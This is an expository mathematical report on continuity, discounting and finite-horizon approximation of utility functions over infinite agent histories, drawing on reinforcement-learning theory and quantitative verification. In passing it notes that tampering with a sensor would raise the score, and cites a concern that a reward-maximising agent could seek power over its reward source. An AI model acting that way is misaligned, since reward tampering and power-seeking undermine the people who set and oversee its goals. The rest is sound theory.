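# Continuity, discounting and the approximation of utility over infinite histories

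## Utility functions over infinite histories

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones, and decision theorists use it to state what an agent is trying to achieve. In the usual textbook case, the outcome is a single thing, such as a prize. For an agent that acts repeatedly, the natural outcome is its whole history, meaning everything it did and saw, in order. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error), program verification and the theory of ideal agents often assume that this history never ends, so their utility functions take infinite sequences as inputs.

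At any moment, a real agent has observed only a finite part of its history. For some utility functions over infinite histories, a long enough initial segment determines the utility almost exactly, but for others even a very long one can leave the range of possible utilities as wide as it was at the start.

### A button and a light

Take a machine with one button and one light. At each step the agent either presses the button or waits, and then sees the light, which is green or red. A *history* is an infinite sequence of such steps,

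$$h = a_1 o_1\, a_2 o_2\, a_3 o_3 \dots$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation that follows it. A *prefix* is the first $n$ steps of a history, for some finite $n$. There are $4^n$ prefixes of length $n$, and uncountably many histories. All the histories that share a given prefix form a *cylinder set*. An agent that has watched the machine for $n$ steps knows which cylinder set its history lies in, and has no direct evidence about which member of that set it is living through. (Usage varies. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, keep the word "history" for the finite kind and call the infinite kind an outcome.)

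The actions come from a *policy* $\pi$, a rule that gives a probability for each action after every prefix, the empty one included. The observations come from an *environment* $\nu$, which gives a probability for each observation after every prefix and next action. Both may depend on the entire past, so a light that turns green only after three presses in a row is a legitimate environment. Multiplying the probabilities step by step gives the probability of any prefix:

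$$P(a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid \text{past})\;\nu(o_t \mid \text{past}, a_t).$$

Suppose that pressing yields green with probability 3/4 and waiting yields green with probability 1/4, whatever happened before. An agent that always presses then sees "green, red" in its first two steps with probability 3/4 · 1/4 = 3/16. Each single infinite history has probability zero in this environment, but sets of histories can still have positive probability. Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result of measure theory, extends the probabilities from cylinder sets to more complicated sets, such as the set of histories in which the light is green infinitely often.

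Given a utility function $u$ on histories, the value of a policy is its expected utility, $V^\pi = \mathbb{E}[u(h)]$, the average of $u$ over the histories that the policy and environment generate together. The optimal value is the supremum of $V^\pi$ over all policies, the smallest number that no policy exceeds. A policy that reaches it may not exist, so theorists often settle for an *ε-optimal* policy, whose value is within ε of the supremum. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) sets up reinforcement learning in this general form and requires $u$ to be bounded so that the expectation is guaranteed to exist and be finite.

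If utility is unbounded, its expectation can be infinite. Let the light be green with probability 1/2 at every step, and let the utility be $2^n$ if the first green light comes at step $n$. This case has probability $2^{-n}$, so each $n$ adds 1 to the expectation, and the sum is infinite. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) concluded that if an agent's uncertainty covers all computable hypotheses and its utility function is unbounded, no policy has a defined expected utility. His proof needs several assumptions, one of which he calls perhaps not so plausible. Utilities from here on are bounded.

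### Six ways to score the light

Let $g_t = 1$ if the light is green at step $t$ and $g_t = 0$ if it is red. Six utilities recur throughout.

| Goal | Utility of the history |
|---|---|
| Discounted count of green steps | $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} g_t$, with $0<\gamma<1$ |
| Green at some time | $\sup_t g_t$ |
| Green always | $\inf_t g_t$ |
| Green infinitely often | $\limsup_{t\to\infty} g_t$ |
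| Eventually always green | $\liminf_{t\to\infty} g_t$ |
| Long-run average of green | $\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t$ |

In the first row, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes each step count for less than the one before, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The next four rows are yes-or-no goals, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a sequence of zeros and ones, the limsup is the larger of the values that occur infinitely often and the liminf is the smaller, so the limsup expresses "infinitely often" and the liminf expresses "eventually always". The last row takes the liminf of the running average because a running average may not converge. For example, if the light is green for 1 step, red for 2, green for 4, red for 8, and so on in doubling blocks, the share of green steps so far keeps swinging between about 1/3 and about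 2/3. The liminf is the cautious choice and gives 1/3, while the limsup would give 2/3.

These formulas apply beyond lights. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) studies nearly the same list as ways of turning an infinite stream of costs or payoffs into one number, such as the largest value for peak power consumption or the long-run average for response time. *QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024), a software tool for analysing such measures, also supports the infimum. Verification researchers have names for the yes-or-no goals: reachability for "some time", safety for "always", Büchi for "infinitely often" and co-Büchi for "eventually always". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) describe familiar control exercises in the same terms in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Balancing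 a pole on a moving cart is an "always" goal, driving an underpowered car up to a hilltop is a "some time" goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is an "eventually always" goal.

The scores come apart quickly. Here are six histories of the light, with $\gamma = 1/2$ for the discounted count:

| Light | Discounted | Some time | Always | Infinitely often | Eventually always | Average |
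|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green at step 1, then red for ever | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red at step 1, then green for ever | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green, red, green, red, … | 0.667 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Green only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 0.816 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubling blocks | 0.617 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Green for ever | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two histories disagree about the light at every single step, and the discounted count ranks them equal. The fourth has the best discounted score of any except the perfect one, though its green steps thin out so fast that their long-run share is zero. (A discount factor of 1/2 is brutal. One nearer to 1 would spread the weight over many more steps and rank the second history far above the first.)

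The value of a policy is distinct from the score of a history. In the earlier environment, pressing gives green with probability 3/4 and waiting gives it with probability 1/4. The expected discounted count is therefore 3/4 for "always press" and 1/4 for "always wait", and the long-run averages are also 3/4 and 1/4. The button makes no difference to the other four goals, because under either policy the light is green at some time and infinitely often with probability 1, and green always or eventually always with probability 0.

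A goal is a *limit goal* if no fixed number of steps is enough to determine, for every history, whether the goal is met. The "some time", "always", "infinitely often" and "eventually always" goals are limit goals, and so is the goal of a high long-run average. "Green at some time" is a limit goal even though an agent may see a green light at step 1, because an agent may also see only red lights for any number of steps and still not know whether a green light will ever appear.

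All six utilities depend only on what passes between the agent and the machine, so if someone tampers with the wiring to make the light always show green, the score is as high as if all were well.

### Why score a history that nobody finishes

Many tasks have no end date. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) contrasts episodic tasks, such as board games, which reset after a finite number of moves, with continuing ones, such as monitoring a site or controlling an industrial process. An engineer could pick a finite horizon for a continuing task, say a million steps, and count green lights up to there. But step 1,000,001 would not affect the score, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to leave the machine in working order at the end. Any other cutoff has the same defect. A specification like "after some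 start-up period the light stays green" expresses what the engineer meant and doesn't require a cutoff.

Every machine stops sooner or later, but assuming infinite histories is fairly harmless because the infinite setting includes the finite one. A *finite-horizon utility* is a function on infinite histories that ignores everything after step $n$, with the same $n$ for all histories. Breakdown or death can be represented by following the last real step with red lights forever, or by allowing histories that stop and scoring those as well, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* does (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, while a risky action gives 2 but half the time ends the interaction before the reward arrives. If step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk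 is worth 2/3. The histories in the rest of this report never stop.

The other reason comes from the theory of ideal agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, as the policy that maximises expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments. The average uses a prior that favours environments with short descriptions. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable agent pursuing a goal.

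In the original version, rewards arrive from outside as part of what the agent observes, and the goal is always to maximise their sum. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) allows the agent's goal to be given by any function from finite interaction histories to numbers between 0 and 1, with AIXI as the special case where that function comes from a reward. Wyeth and Hutter go further and replace the discounted reward sum with a utility function over whole histories, finite or infinite. Part of their motive is safety, because an agent that maximises an external reward signal would arguably try to gain power over whatever delivers the signal. They would rather have a goal that a user can specify. They require the utility function to be continuous (roughly, a long enough prefix of a history must determine its utility to any desired accuracy), because without some such condition there may be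 no best policy.

It is debatable whether anyone needs this much freedom. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that maximising an expected sum of rewards captures all that we mean by goals and purposes. Some theorems derive a reward sum from axioms about preferences, but Wyeth and Hutter observe that these typically depend on Markov assumptions, under which the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. An agent that knows only its own past actions and observations cannot rely on those assumptions in an arbitrary environment.

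### Three kinds of finite agent

A finite agent cannot see the whole history, but "finite" can mean at least three things here, and they set different limits.

An agent that has read only a prefix of a history has no access to later steps, even with unlimited intelligence and memory. It can only determine a range for the utility, from the lowest to the highest among the histories that share that prefix (its cylinder set). After a hundred red lights, the range for "green at some time" is still 0 to 1, and one green light narrows it to the single value 1. For "green always", the range stays at 0 to 1 after any number of green lights, and one red light narrows it to 0.

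It can also mean an agent with a fixed finite memory. Kazemi and colleagues define such an agent as a machine with finitely many internal states, one rule that updates the state after each step and another that picks the next action. It may run for ever, but it cannot keep an exact count of green steps, because the count outgrows any fixed number of states. This limit is independent of the previous one. Two states, "last light green" and "last light red", are enough to track "green infinitely often", since the goal holds exactly when the machine enters the first state infinitely often, but no prefix decides whether it does. Conversely, two million steps decide whether the second million lights repeat the first million exactly, but a machine that checks this needs at least $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states to distinguish all possible first halves.

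Finally, "finite agent" can mean a computer program with unlimited memory that must answer in finite time. Like the prefix reader, such a program has read only finitely many steps of its input when it answers. It must also compute the score from those steps. Suppose a green light at step $t$ earns $2^{-t}$ if the $t$-th program in some standard list eventually halts, and nothing otherwise. The first twenty steps determine the total to within one part in a million for anyone who knows the weights. But no program can compute all the weights, because doing so would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

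An agent may be able to act on a utility even if it cannot approximate that utility to arbitrary accuracy. Suppose the agent knows that pressing the button at every step keeps the light green. Then "always press" achieves "eventually always green" with certainty, although no finite prefix of the history is enough on its own to establish that the goal has been met. Without that knowledge, the agent has to learn what the button does from a finite number of presses, which is a different problem.

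## Continuity and approximation from a finite beginning

An agent that has read $n$ steps must give the same estimate for every history in its cylinder set. The variation in utility across that set limits how accurate the estimate can be. If the utility is continuous, this variation shrinks to zero as the prefix grows.

### Distance between histories

Two histories are close if they agree for many steps before they first differ. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, put the distance between two different histories at

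$$d(h,h') = 2^{-n},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps they share before the first difference. The distance from a history to itself is 0. Nothing after the first difference counts. Two histories that differ at step 3 and nowhere else are at distance 1/4, while two that agree for ten steps and then disagree for ever are at distance 1/1024. The number 2 has no significance, since any other distance that shrinks to zero as the shared prefix grows gives the same notion of continuity.

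The histories within distance $2^{-n}$ of $h$ are exactly the members of the cylinder set of its first $n$ steps. A set of histories is *open* if every history in it has a prefix whose whole cylinder set lies inside the set. It is *closed* if its complement is open. "Green at some time" is open, because the prefix up to the first green light guarantees membership, and "green always" is closed, because the prefix up to the first red light rules it out. Cylinder sets are both. Mathematicians call this collection of open sets the Cantor topology or the product topology, and Wyeth and Hutter use it too. (Other topologies on histories exist, and some of them make different utilities continuous.)

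A utility $u$ is *continuous at* a history $h$ if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an $n$ such that $|u(h') - u(h)| \le \varepsilon$ for every $h'$ with the same first $n$ steps as $h$. It is *continuous* if this holds at every history. If $u$ is continuous, a long enough finite prefix of any history determines its utility to any desired accuracy.

A utility function is discontinuous if continuity fails at even one history. "Green at some time" is continuous at every history except the one that is red for ever. That history has utility 0, but each of its prefixes also begins histories with utility 1.

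### One horizon for all histories

The definition allows $n$ to depend on the history. For all it says, an accuracy of 0.01 might take ten steps on one history, ten billion on another, and so on without limit. But if each step has only finitely many possibilities, that cannot happen, and the following three statements about a utility $u$ are equivalent:

- $u$ is continuous.
- $u$ has a common horizon for every error: for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an $n$ such that any two histories with the same first $n$ steps have utilities within $\varepsilon$ of each other.
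- Finite-horizon utilities approximate $u$ uniformly: for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a finite-horizon utility $v$ with $|u(h) - v(h)| \le \varepsilon$ for every history $h$.

Boker and colleagues call a utility with common horizons "discounting", even if its definition contains no discount factor, while Yang and colleagues use the standard name, uniform continuity. Both papers cite the Heine–Cantor theorem, which covers continuous functions on any compact metric space, to show that continuity implies common horizons. There is also a direct proof for histories.

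Start with a common horizon $n$ for some $\varepsilon$, and construct the approximation. Choose one infinite continuation $c$, for example "wait, red" repeated for ever. To score a history, cut it off after $n$ steps, append $c$, and take the utility of the result:

$$v(h) = u(h_{1:n}\,c),$$

where $h_{1:n}$ is the prefix of length $n$. This $v$ depends only on the first $n$ steps, so for the machine with the button and the light it amounts to a table with $4^n$ entries. The original history and the patched one share $n$ steps, so their utilities are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and the choice of $c$ makes no difference to this guarantee.

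Uniform approximation also implies continuity. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, take a finite-horizon $v$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $u$ on every history, and let $n$ be its horizon. Two histories with the same first $n$ steps have the same value under $v$. Their utilities under $u$ are each within $\varepsilon/2$ of that value, so they are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. This $n$ is a common horizon for all histories, so $u$ is continuous.

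The remaining step, from continuity to a common horizon, uses finiteness. Suppose that $u$ is continuous but that for some $\varepsilon$ no common horizon exists. Call a prefix *unsettled* if its cylinder set contains two histories whose utilities differ by more than $\varepsilon$. By assumption, there are unsettled prefixes of every length. If a prefix is unsettled, so is every shorter beginning of it, because the shorter beginning's cylinder set contains that of the prefix. The unsettled prefixes therefore form an infinite tree rooted at the empty prefix, with at most four branches at each point.

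Such a tree has an infinite path by König's lemma, and we can construct the path one step at a time. There are infinitely many unsettled prefixes, and each non-empty one begins with one of four possible steps, so infinitely many begin with the same step. We take that step first, then repeat the argument to choose a second step, a third, and so on. This gives a history $h$ whose every prefix is unsettled. But $u$ is continuous at $h$, so for some $n$ all histories with the same first $n$ steps as $h$ have utilities within $\varepsilon/2$ of $u(h)$, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The prefix of $h$ of length $n$ is therefore settled, which is a contradiction.

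The *horizon function* of a continuous utility gives, for each $\varepsilon$, the smallest common horizon. Continuity guarantees only that this horizon is finite, so it can be large. For example, the utility that is 1 if the light is green at step one million and 0 otherwise is continuous, and its horizon is a million steps for every $\varepsilon$ below 1.

The theorem implies that every continuous utility is bounded. For $\varepsilon = 1$ there is a horizon $n$ such that the utility varies by at most 1 within each cylinder set, and there are only $4^n$ prefixes of length $n$. The theorem also implies that every continuous yes-or-no goal is a finite-horizon one. For $\varepsilon = 1/2$ there is a horizon $n$ such that any two histories with the same first $n$ steps have utilities within 1/2 of each other, and since the only possible utilities are 0 and 1, the two utilities are equal. Every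 yes-or-no limit goal is therefore discontinuous.

If $v$ approximates $u$ uniformly, to within $\varepsilon$ on every history, then their expected values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ under every policy and in every environment, so a policy that is optimal for $v$ is $2\varepsilon$-optimal for $u$. Yang and colleagues begin their proof about learning by using this kind of approximation to reduce a uniformly continuous objective to a finite-horizon problem.

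### The smallest possible error

Extending every prefix in one fixed way is convenient, but it is not the most accurate method. For a prefix $s$, let $M(s)$ be the supremum of the utilities in its cylinder set and $m(s)$ the infimum. A utility with horizon $n$ must give all these histories the same number $x$, so its worst error on the cylinder set is the larger of $M(s) - x$ and $x - m(s)$. These two add up to $M(s) - m(s)$, so the larger is at least half of that, and the midpoint $x = (M(s)+m(s))/2$ achieves exactly half. Using the midpoint for every prefix of length $n$ gives the best possible worst-case error:

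$$E_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{|s| = n}\,\bigl(M(s) - m(s)\bigr).$$

If utility is the discounted count of green lights with $\gamma = 1/2$, and the first two lights are green and red, the green light contributes 0.5 and later lights can add between 0 and 0.25. Appending red lights forever gives an estimate of 0.5, which may be off by as much as 0.25. The midpoint, 0.625, is off by at most 0.125. In general, the worst-case error of a fixed extension can be twice the smallest possible, but no more. The fixed extension needs only one evaluation of the utility per prefix, whereas the midpoint requires the highest and lowest values over infinitely many histories.

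For "green at some time", the utility after $n$ red lights could still be as low as 0 or as high as 1, so $E_n = 1/2$ for every $n$. In the worst case, observing a million steps gives no better an estimate than answering 1/2 before the machine is switched on.

The formula also shows what remains of a utility that is only partly discontinuous. Give weight 0.9 to the same discounted count and weight 0.1 to "green infinitely often". After $n$ steps the discounted part can still vary by $0.9 \cdot 2^{-n}$, and the other part by the full 0.1, so

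$$E_n = 0.45 \cdot 2^{-n} + 0.05.$$

The error falls towards 0.05 and never below it. More generally, for any bounded utility on these histories, the gap $M(s) - m(s)$ shrinks to a limit as the prefix $s$ of a given history gets longer. This limit is the size of the jump at that history. By König's lemma again, the error $E_n$ converges to half the largest jump, which is zero exactly when the utility is continuous.

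### Infinitely many possibilities in one step

Suppose the machine first displays a natural number $k$ and then runs as before. The utility is 1 if the light is green at step $k$ and 0 otherwise. This utility is continuous, because anyone who reads the number and the next $k$ steps knows its value exactly. But no single finite horizon is long enough for every history. For any $n$, the display may show $n$, and a reader who stops after the display and $n-1$ steps has not seen the light that determines the utility. The best worst-case error with any finite horizon is therefore 1/2, the same as for "green at some time".

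König's lemma no longer applies, because the tree of unsettled prefixes has infinitely many branches at its root, one for each number. Each branch ends after finitely many steps, so the tree has no infinite path, but the branches can be arbitrarily long. If the display stopped at 1,000, the number and a thousand steps would be enough to settle the utility of every history. A continuous utility can also be unbounded, as it is when it equals the displayed number $k$.

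Infinite alphabets arise when a theorist lets rewards be arbitrary numbers, even though real instruments have finitely many readings. Yang and colleagues do this when they define a single objective for many environments, as a function of a stream of "features" that may be any rational numbers. A labelling function then assigns a feature to each state and action in a given environment. Since they assume finitely many states and actions, only finitely many features can occur in any one environment, and continuity again implies a common horizon there. The horizon may differ between environments. For a discounted sum, it grows with the largest reward that the labelling function assigns.

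### Bounds from one side

A utility that lacks good two-sided approximations may still have good bounds on one side. Let $U_n(h)$ be the supremum of the utilities of all histories with the same first $n$ steps as $h$, and $L_n(h)$ the infimum. In other words, $U_n$ assumes the best continuation and $L_n$ the worst. Both are finite-horizon utilities, and

$$L_n(h) \le u(h) \le U_n(h).$$

As $n$ grows, the upper bound never increases and the lower bound never decreases. The utility is *upper semicontinuous* if $U_n(h)$ converges to $u(h)$ for every history $h$, and *lower semicontinuous* if $L_n(h)$ converges to $u(h)$ for every $h$. It is continuous exactly when both conditions hold.

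"Green always" is upper semicontinuous. Its upper bound is 1 until the first red light and 0 from then on, so it eventually reaches the right value on every history, but its lower bound stays at 0 even if the light is always green. "Green at some time" is lower semicontinuous because its lower bound eventually reaches the right value on every history, but its upper bound stays at 1 even if the light is never green. For "green infinitely often", the bounds stay at 0 and 1 on every history.

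Convergence from one side is a much weaker guarantee than continuity, because no single horizon is long enough for every history. However large $n$ is, the upper bound for "green always" after $n$ steps is wrong by 1 on any history whose first red light comes at step $n+1$. If an upper and a lower bound both converge, an agent can tell from the gap between them how large the error can still be. With only an upper bound, even an accurate one, the agent can't tell how far below it the utility might be.

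Verification researchers reached the same notions by studying *safety*. A yes-or-no goal is a safety goal if every violation can be detected from some finite prefix. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) extend this definition to numerical scores in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*. They call a score safe if every false claim of the form "the value is at least $v$" can be refuted from a prefix, and they prove that the safe scores are exactly the upper semicontinuous ones. Co-safe scores are defined the same way using claims of the form "the value is at most $v$", and they are the lower semicontinuous ones.

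The definition needs the wording "at least", because even a discounted sum would fail it if the claims said "greater than". On a history that is red forever, for example, the discounted count of green lights is 0, so the claim "the value is greater than 0" is false. But no prefix refutes it, since a green light may still come.

The running example is a server that receives requests, grants them, and counts the clock ticks in between. The shortest response time in the whole history is safe, because after one quick response it can never exceed that response's time. The longest response time is co-safe, because after one slow response it can never fall below that response's time. The average response time is neither, because after any prefix, a request that the server never grants would drive the average to infinity, and an endless run of immediate grants would bring it down to zero.

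Longer prefixes of a history can eventually exclude each wrong value separately and still not give close bounds on the utility. Let the utility be $1 - 2^{-r}$ if the first green light comes at step $r$, and 0 if no green light ever comes. (Henzinger and colleagues use an unbounded version of this example.) On the all-red history, each value $1 - 2^{-r}$ becomes impossible once step $r$ has passed without a green light. Values closer to 1 always remain possible, so the upper bound stays at 1 while the true utility is 0. No continuation achieves this bound, since a first green light at step $r$ leaves the utility $2^{-r}$ short of 1.

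The limit of the upper bounds is itself a utility, called the *safety closure*. It is the lowest upper semicontinuous utility that is nowhere below the original. Henzinger and colleagues prove that every utility is the pointwise minimum of its safety closure and a "live" utility. A utility is live if its safety closure is strictly above it wherever it is below the maximum, so the upper bounds never converge to the true value there. For example, suppose a server's utility is its average response time if no request ever waits more than ten ticks, and 0 otherwise. The safety closure is 10 if every wait stays within the limit and 0 if any exceeds it, so a prefix is enough to establish a breach. The live part captures the average, which a prefix does not constrain.

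Boker and colleagues ask whether an algorithm can recognise safety. They consider scores that a finite-state machine computes by assigning a number to each transition and combining the resulting sequence with a rule such as the infimum, the discounted sum or the long-run average. With the infimum or the discounted sum, every such machine is safe. With the long-run average, only some are, such as a machine whose first step commits it for ever to a constant payoff. Boker and colleagues test for safety in this case by reducing the question to whether a machine gives every input the same value. They do not directly compare the machine with its safety closure, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two long-run-average machines agree on every input. Their procedure always terminates, although it may need memory exponential in the size of the machine.

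### Monitors with finitely many states

Two-sided bounds also limit how much a monitor has to store. Henzinger and colleagues call a score $\alpha$-safe if its safety closure exceeds it by at most $\alpha$ on every history, and $\beta$-co-safe if its co-safety closure falls below it by at most $\beta$. They use König's lemma to show that if a score is both, then for any $\delta$ above $\alpha + \beta$, only finitely many prefixes leave a gap of $\delta$ or more between the upper and lower bounds. A monitor with finitely many states can therefore store the whole prefix until the gap drops below $\delta$, and then keep its answer fixed.

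For a continuous utility $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, so such a monitor exists for every positive error. One of their examples is a discounted form of "green always", with utility 1 if the light stays green for ever and $1 - 2^{-r}$ if the first red light comes at step $r$. After $n$ green lights the possible values run from $1 - 2^{-(n+1)}$ to 1. After six, the range is 1/128 wide, so a monitor that answers 1 from then on is off by less than 0.01. Thirteen states are enough: seven to count from zero to six green lights, and six to record at which of the first six steps a red light came. (The "1 −" in the formula is essential. Boker and colleagues give the failing score as $2^{-r}$, under which histories that fail very late score almost 0 while the all-green history scores 1, and that utility is not continuous.)

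Thirteen is small, but a finite number can also be very large. The earlier test of whether the second million lights repeat the first depends on two million lights.

For discontinuous scores the result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, every score with both kinds of approximation can be monitored "arbitrarily precisely", but the theorem shows only that any error above $\alpha + \beta$ is achievable. Every utility between 0 and 1 is 1-safe and 1-co-safe, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the theorem guarantees only errors above 2, which any constant answer between 0 and 1 achieves. Even when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small, the bound can be loose. For the mixture of a discounted count and "green infinitely often", both are 0.1, so the theorem shows that any error above 0.2 is achievable, but a monitor that answers with the midpoint can bring the error as close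 to 0.05 as desired.

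## Discounted utility

So far, the discounted count of green lights with γ = 1/2 has been the main example of a continuous utility. Every discount factor below 1 gives a continuous utility too, as long as the rewards are bounded. Suppose each step $t$ of a history earns a *reward* $r_t$ between 0 and 1, which may depend on everything that has happened up to and including that step. The discounted sum is

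$$u(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t, \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

(Authors who number the steps from 0 write $\gamma^t r_t$ for the same thing.)

Take two histories with the same first $n$ steps. Their rewards agree up to step $n$ and differ by at most 1 at each later step, so

$$|u(h)-u(h')| \;\le\; \gamma^n + \gamma^{n+1} + \gamma^{n+2} + \dots \;=\; \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last equality holds because multiplying the infinite sum $S$ by $\gamma$ removes its first term, so $\gamma S = S - \gamma^n$ and therefore $S = \gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. The bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows and is the same for every pair of histories, so for each allowed error there is a horizon that works for all histories, and $u$ is continuous. For the light, the bound is exact, because one history may stay green after step $n$ while the other stays red.

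The horizon for an error ε is the smallest $n$ with $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma) \le \varepsilon$, which is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\bigr)}{\ln \gamma} \right\rceil.$$

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a prefix of 65 steps leaves a gap of 0.0106 and one of 66 steps leaves a gap of 0.0096, so the horizon is 66 steps.

| γ | Largest possible sum | Horizon for error 0.01 | Horizon after multiplying the sum by 1−γ |
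|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 | 4,603 |

The horizons in the last column are shorter because the same error is a larger share of the range. An error of 0.01 is one part in 100,000 of a sum that can reach 1,000, but one part in 100 of a sum scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After scaling, the gap is $\gamma^n$ and the horizon is $\lceil \log_\gamma \varepsilon \rceil$, the formula in Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

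An agent that only needs an estimate within 0.01 of the truth can answer with the midpoint of the possible values, which halves the error. For the unscaled sum with γ = 0.9, it then needs 59 steps instead of 66. This saves the time the remaining weight takes to halve. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) calls this time the effective horizon and gives it as $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$. That is about 7 steps for γ = 0.9, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999.

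The discount factor may also vary. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, let the reward and the discount factor depend on the whole past, and prove that the sum is still continuous if the rewards are bounded and every discount factor stays below a fixed bound less than 1. Without that bound, the sum can be infinite even if every factor is below 1. For example, if the factor after step $t$ is $1 - 1/(t+1)^2$, the product of the factors never falls below 1/2, so a history that earns 1 at every step has an infinite sum.

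### Other weights

The proof used only the fact that the weights $\gamma^{t-1}$ have a finite sum, so it also works for any non-negative weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ with a finite sum. The gap after $n$ steps is then at most $\gamma_{n+1} + \gamma_{n+2} + \dots$, which shrinks to zero because it is the tail of a convergent series. The weighted sum is therefore continuous. Wyeth and Hutter use reward sums of this general form.

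The length of the horizon depends on how fast the tail shrinks. For the weights $1/t^2$, comparison with an integral shows that the tail is between $1/(n+1)$ and $1/n$, so the horizon is about $1/\varepsilon$. The similar weights $1/(t(t+1))$, from Hutter's paper, have a tail of exactly $1/(n+1)$, because each weight equals $1/t - 1/(t+1)$ and neighbouring terms cancel.

| Weight of step $t$ | Gap after $n$ steps | Horizon for error 0.01 |
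|---|---|---|
| $0.9^{t-1}$ | $10 \cdot 0.9^n$ | 66 |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | $1/(n+1)$ | 99 |
| $1/t^2$ | about $1/n$ | 100 |
| $1/t^{1.1}$ | about $10/n^{0.1}$ | about $10^{30}$ |
| $1/\bigl((t+1)\ln^2(t+1)\bigr)$ | about $1/\ln n$ | about $3 \times 10^{43}$ |
| $1/t$ | infinite | none |

The fifth row is continuous, and no physical agent will ever live through its horizon.

The weights $1/t$ in the last row have an infinite sum. Steps 3 and 4 together contribute at least 1/2, as do steps 5 to 8 and every later block that doubles the number of steps. The sum grows slowly (the first million weights add up to about 14.4), but the weights remaining after any step still have an infinite sum. A light that is green forever would therefore have infinite utility. So a weighted count of green lights is continuous exactly when its weights have a finite sum.

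Hutter is also interested in slowly shrinking weights because they let an agent look further ahead as it ages, without anyone choosing a time scale in advance. An agent at step $k$ compares future steps by their remaining weights, and its effective horizon is the number of upcoming steps that contain half of the remaining total. This number is the same at every age under geometric weights, but equals $k$ under $1/(t(t+1))$. Some theorems instead need the effective horizon to stay below a fixed bound at every age. Kim and Lee extend their results to discount sequences that shrink faster than a geometric one, which satisfy this condition.

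### Rewards that outgrow the discount

If rewards can grow without limit, the result depends on whether the discount shrinks them faster than they grow. Suppose a green light at step $t$ gives a reward of $1.1^{t-1}$, which grows by 10 per cent per step, and let γ = 0.9. The discounted reward is $(0.9 \cdot 1.1)^{t-1} = 0.99^{t-1}$, the same as for a constant reward with γ = 0.99, so the horizon for an error of 0.01 rises from 66 steps to 917. With growth of 12 per cent the product is 1.008, so each green light adds more to the sum than the one before it, and the sum diverges if the light stays green. In general, a discounted sum of non-negative rewards is continuous if it stays finite when every $r_t$ takes the largest value possible at step $t$ on any history.

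A discounted sum can be finite on every history and still be discontinuous. Let γ = 1/2, and give a single reward of $2^{r-1}$ for the first green light, where $r$ is the step at which it appears. The discount cancels the growth in the reward, so the total is 1 no matter when the first green light appears, and 0 if none ever does. This discounted sum therefore expresses "green at some time", a discontinuous limit goal. Each history has at most one non-zero reward, but no single bound covers the rewards of all histories.

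### Continuity without a discount factor

Suppose the utility is $1/t$ if the agent first presses the button at step $t$, and 0 if it never does. Once the agent has pressed the button, the prefix determines the utility. After $n$ steps without a press, the utility is at least 0 and at most $1/(n+1)$, which the agent gets by pressing at the next step. So the first $n$ steps always determine the utility to within $1/(n+1)$. This bound goes to 0 as $n$ grows, so the utility is continuous, and 99 steps are enough to approximate it with an error of at most 0.01.

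No discounted sum with bounded rewards and a fixed γ below 1 equals this utility, even if each reward may depend on the whole past. If rewards lie between $-W$ and $W$, the discounted sums of two histories that share their first $n$ steps differ by at most $2W\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. But the actual gap in utility after $n$ steps of waiting is exactly $1/(n+1)$, which exceeds this bound for large $n$, whatever $W$ and γ are.

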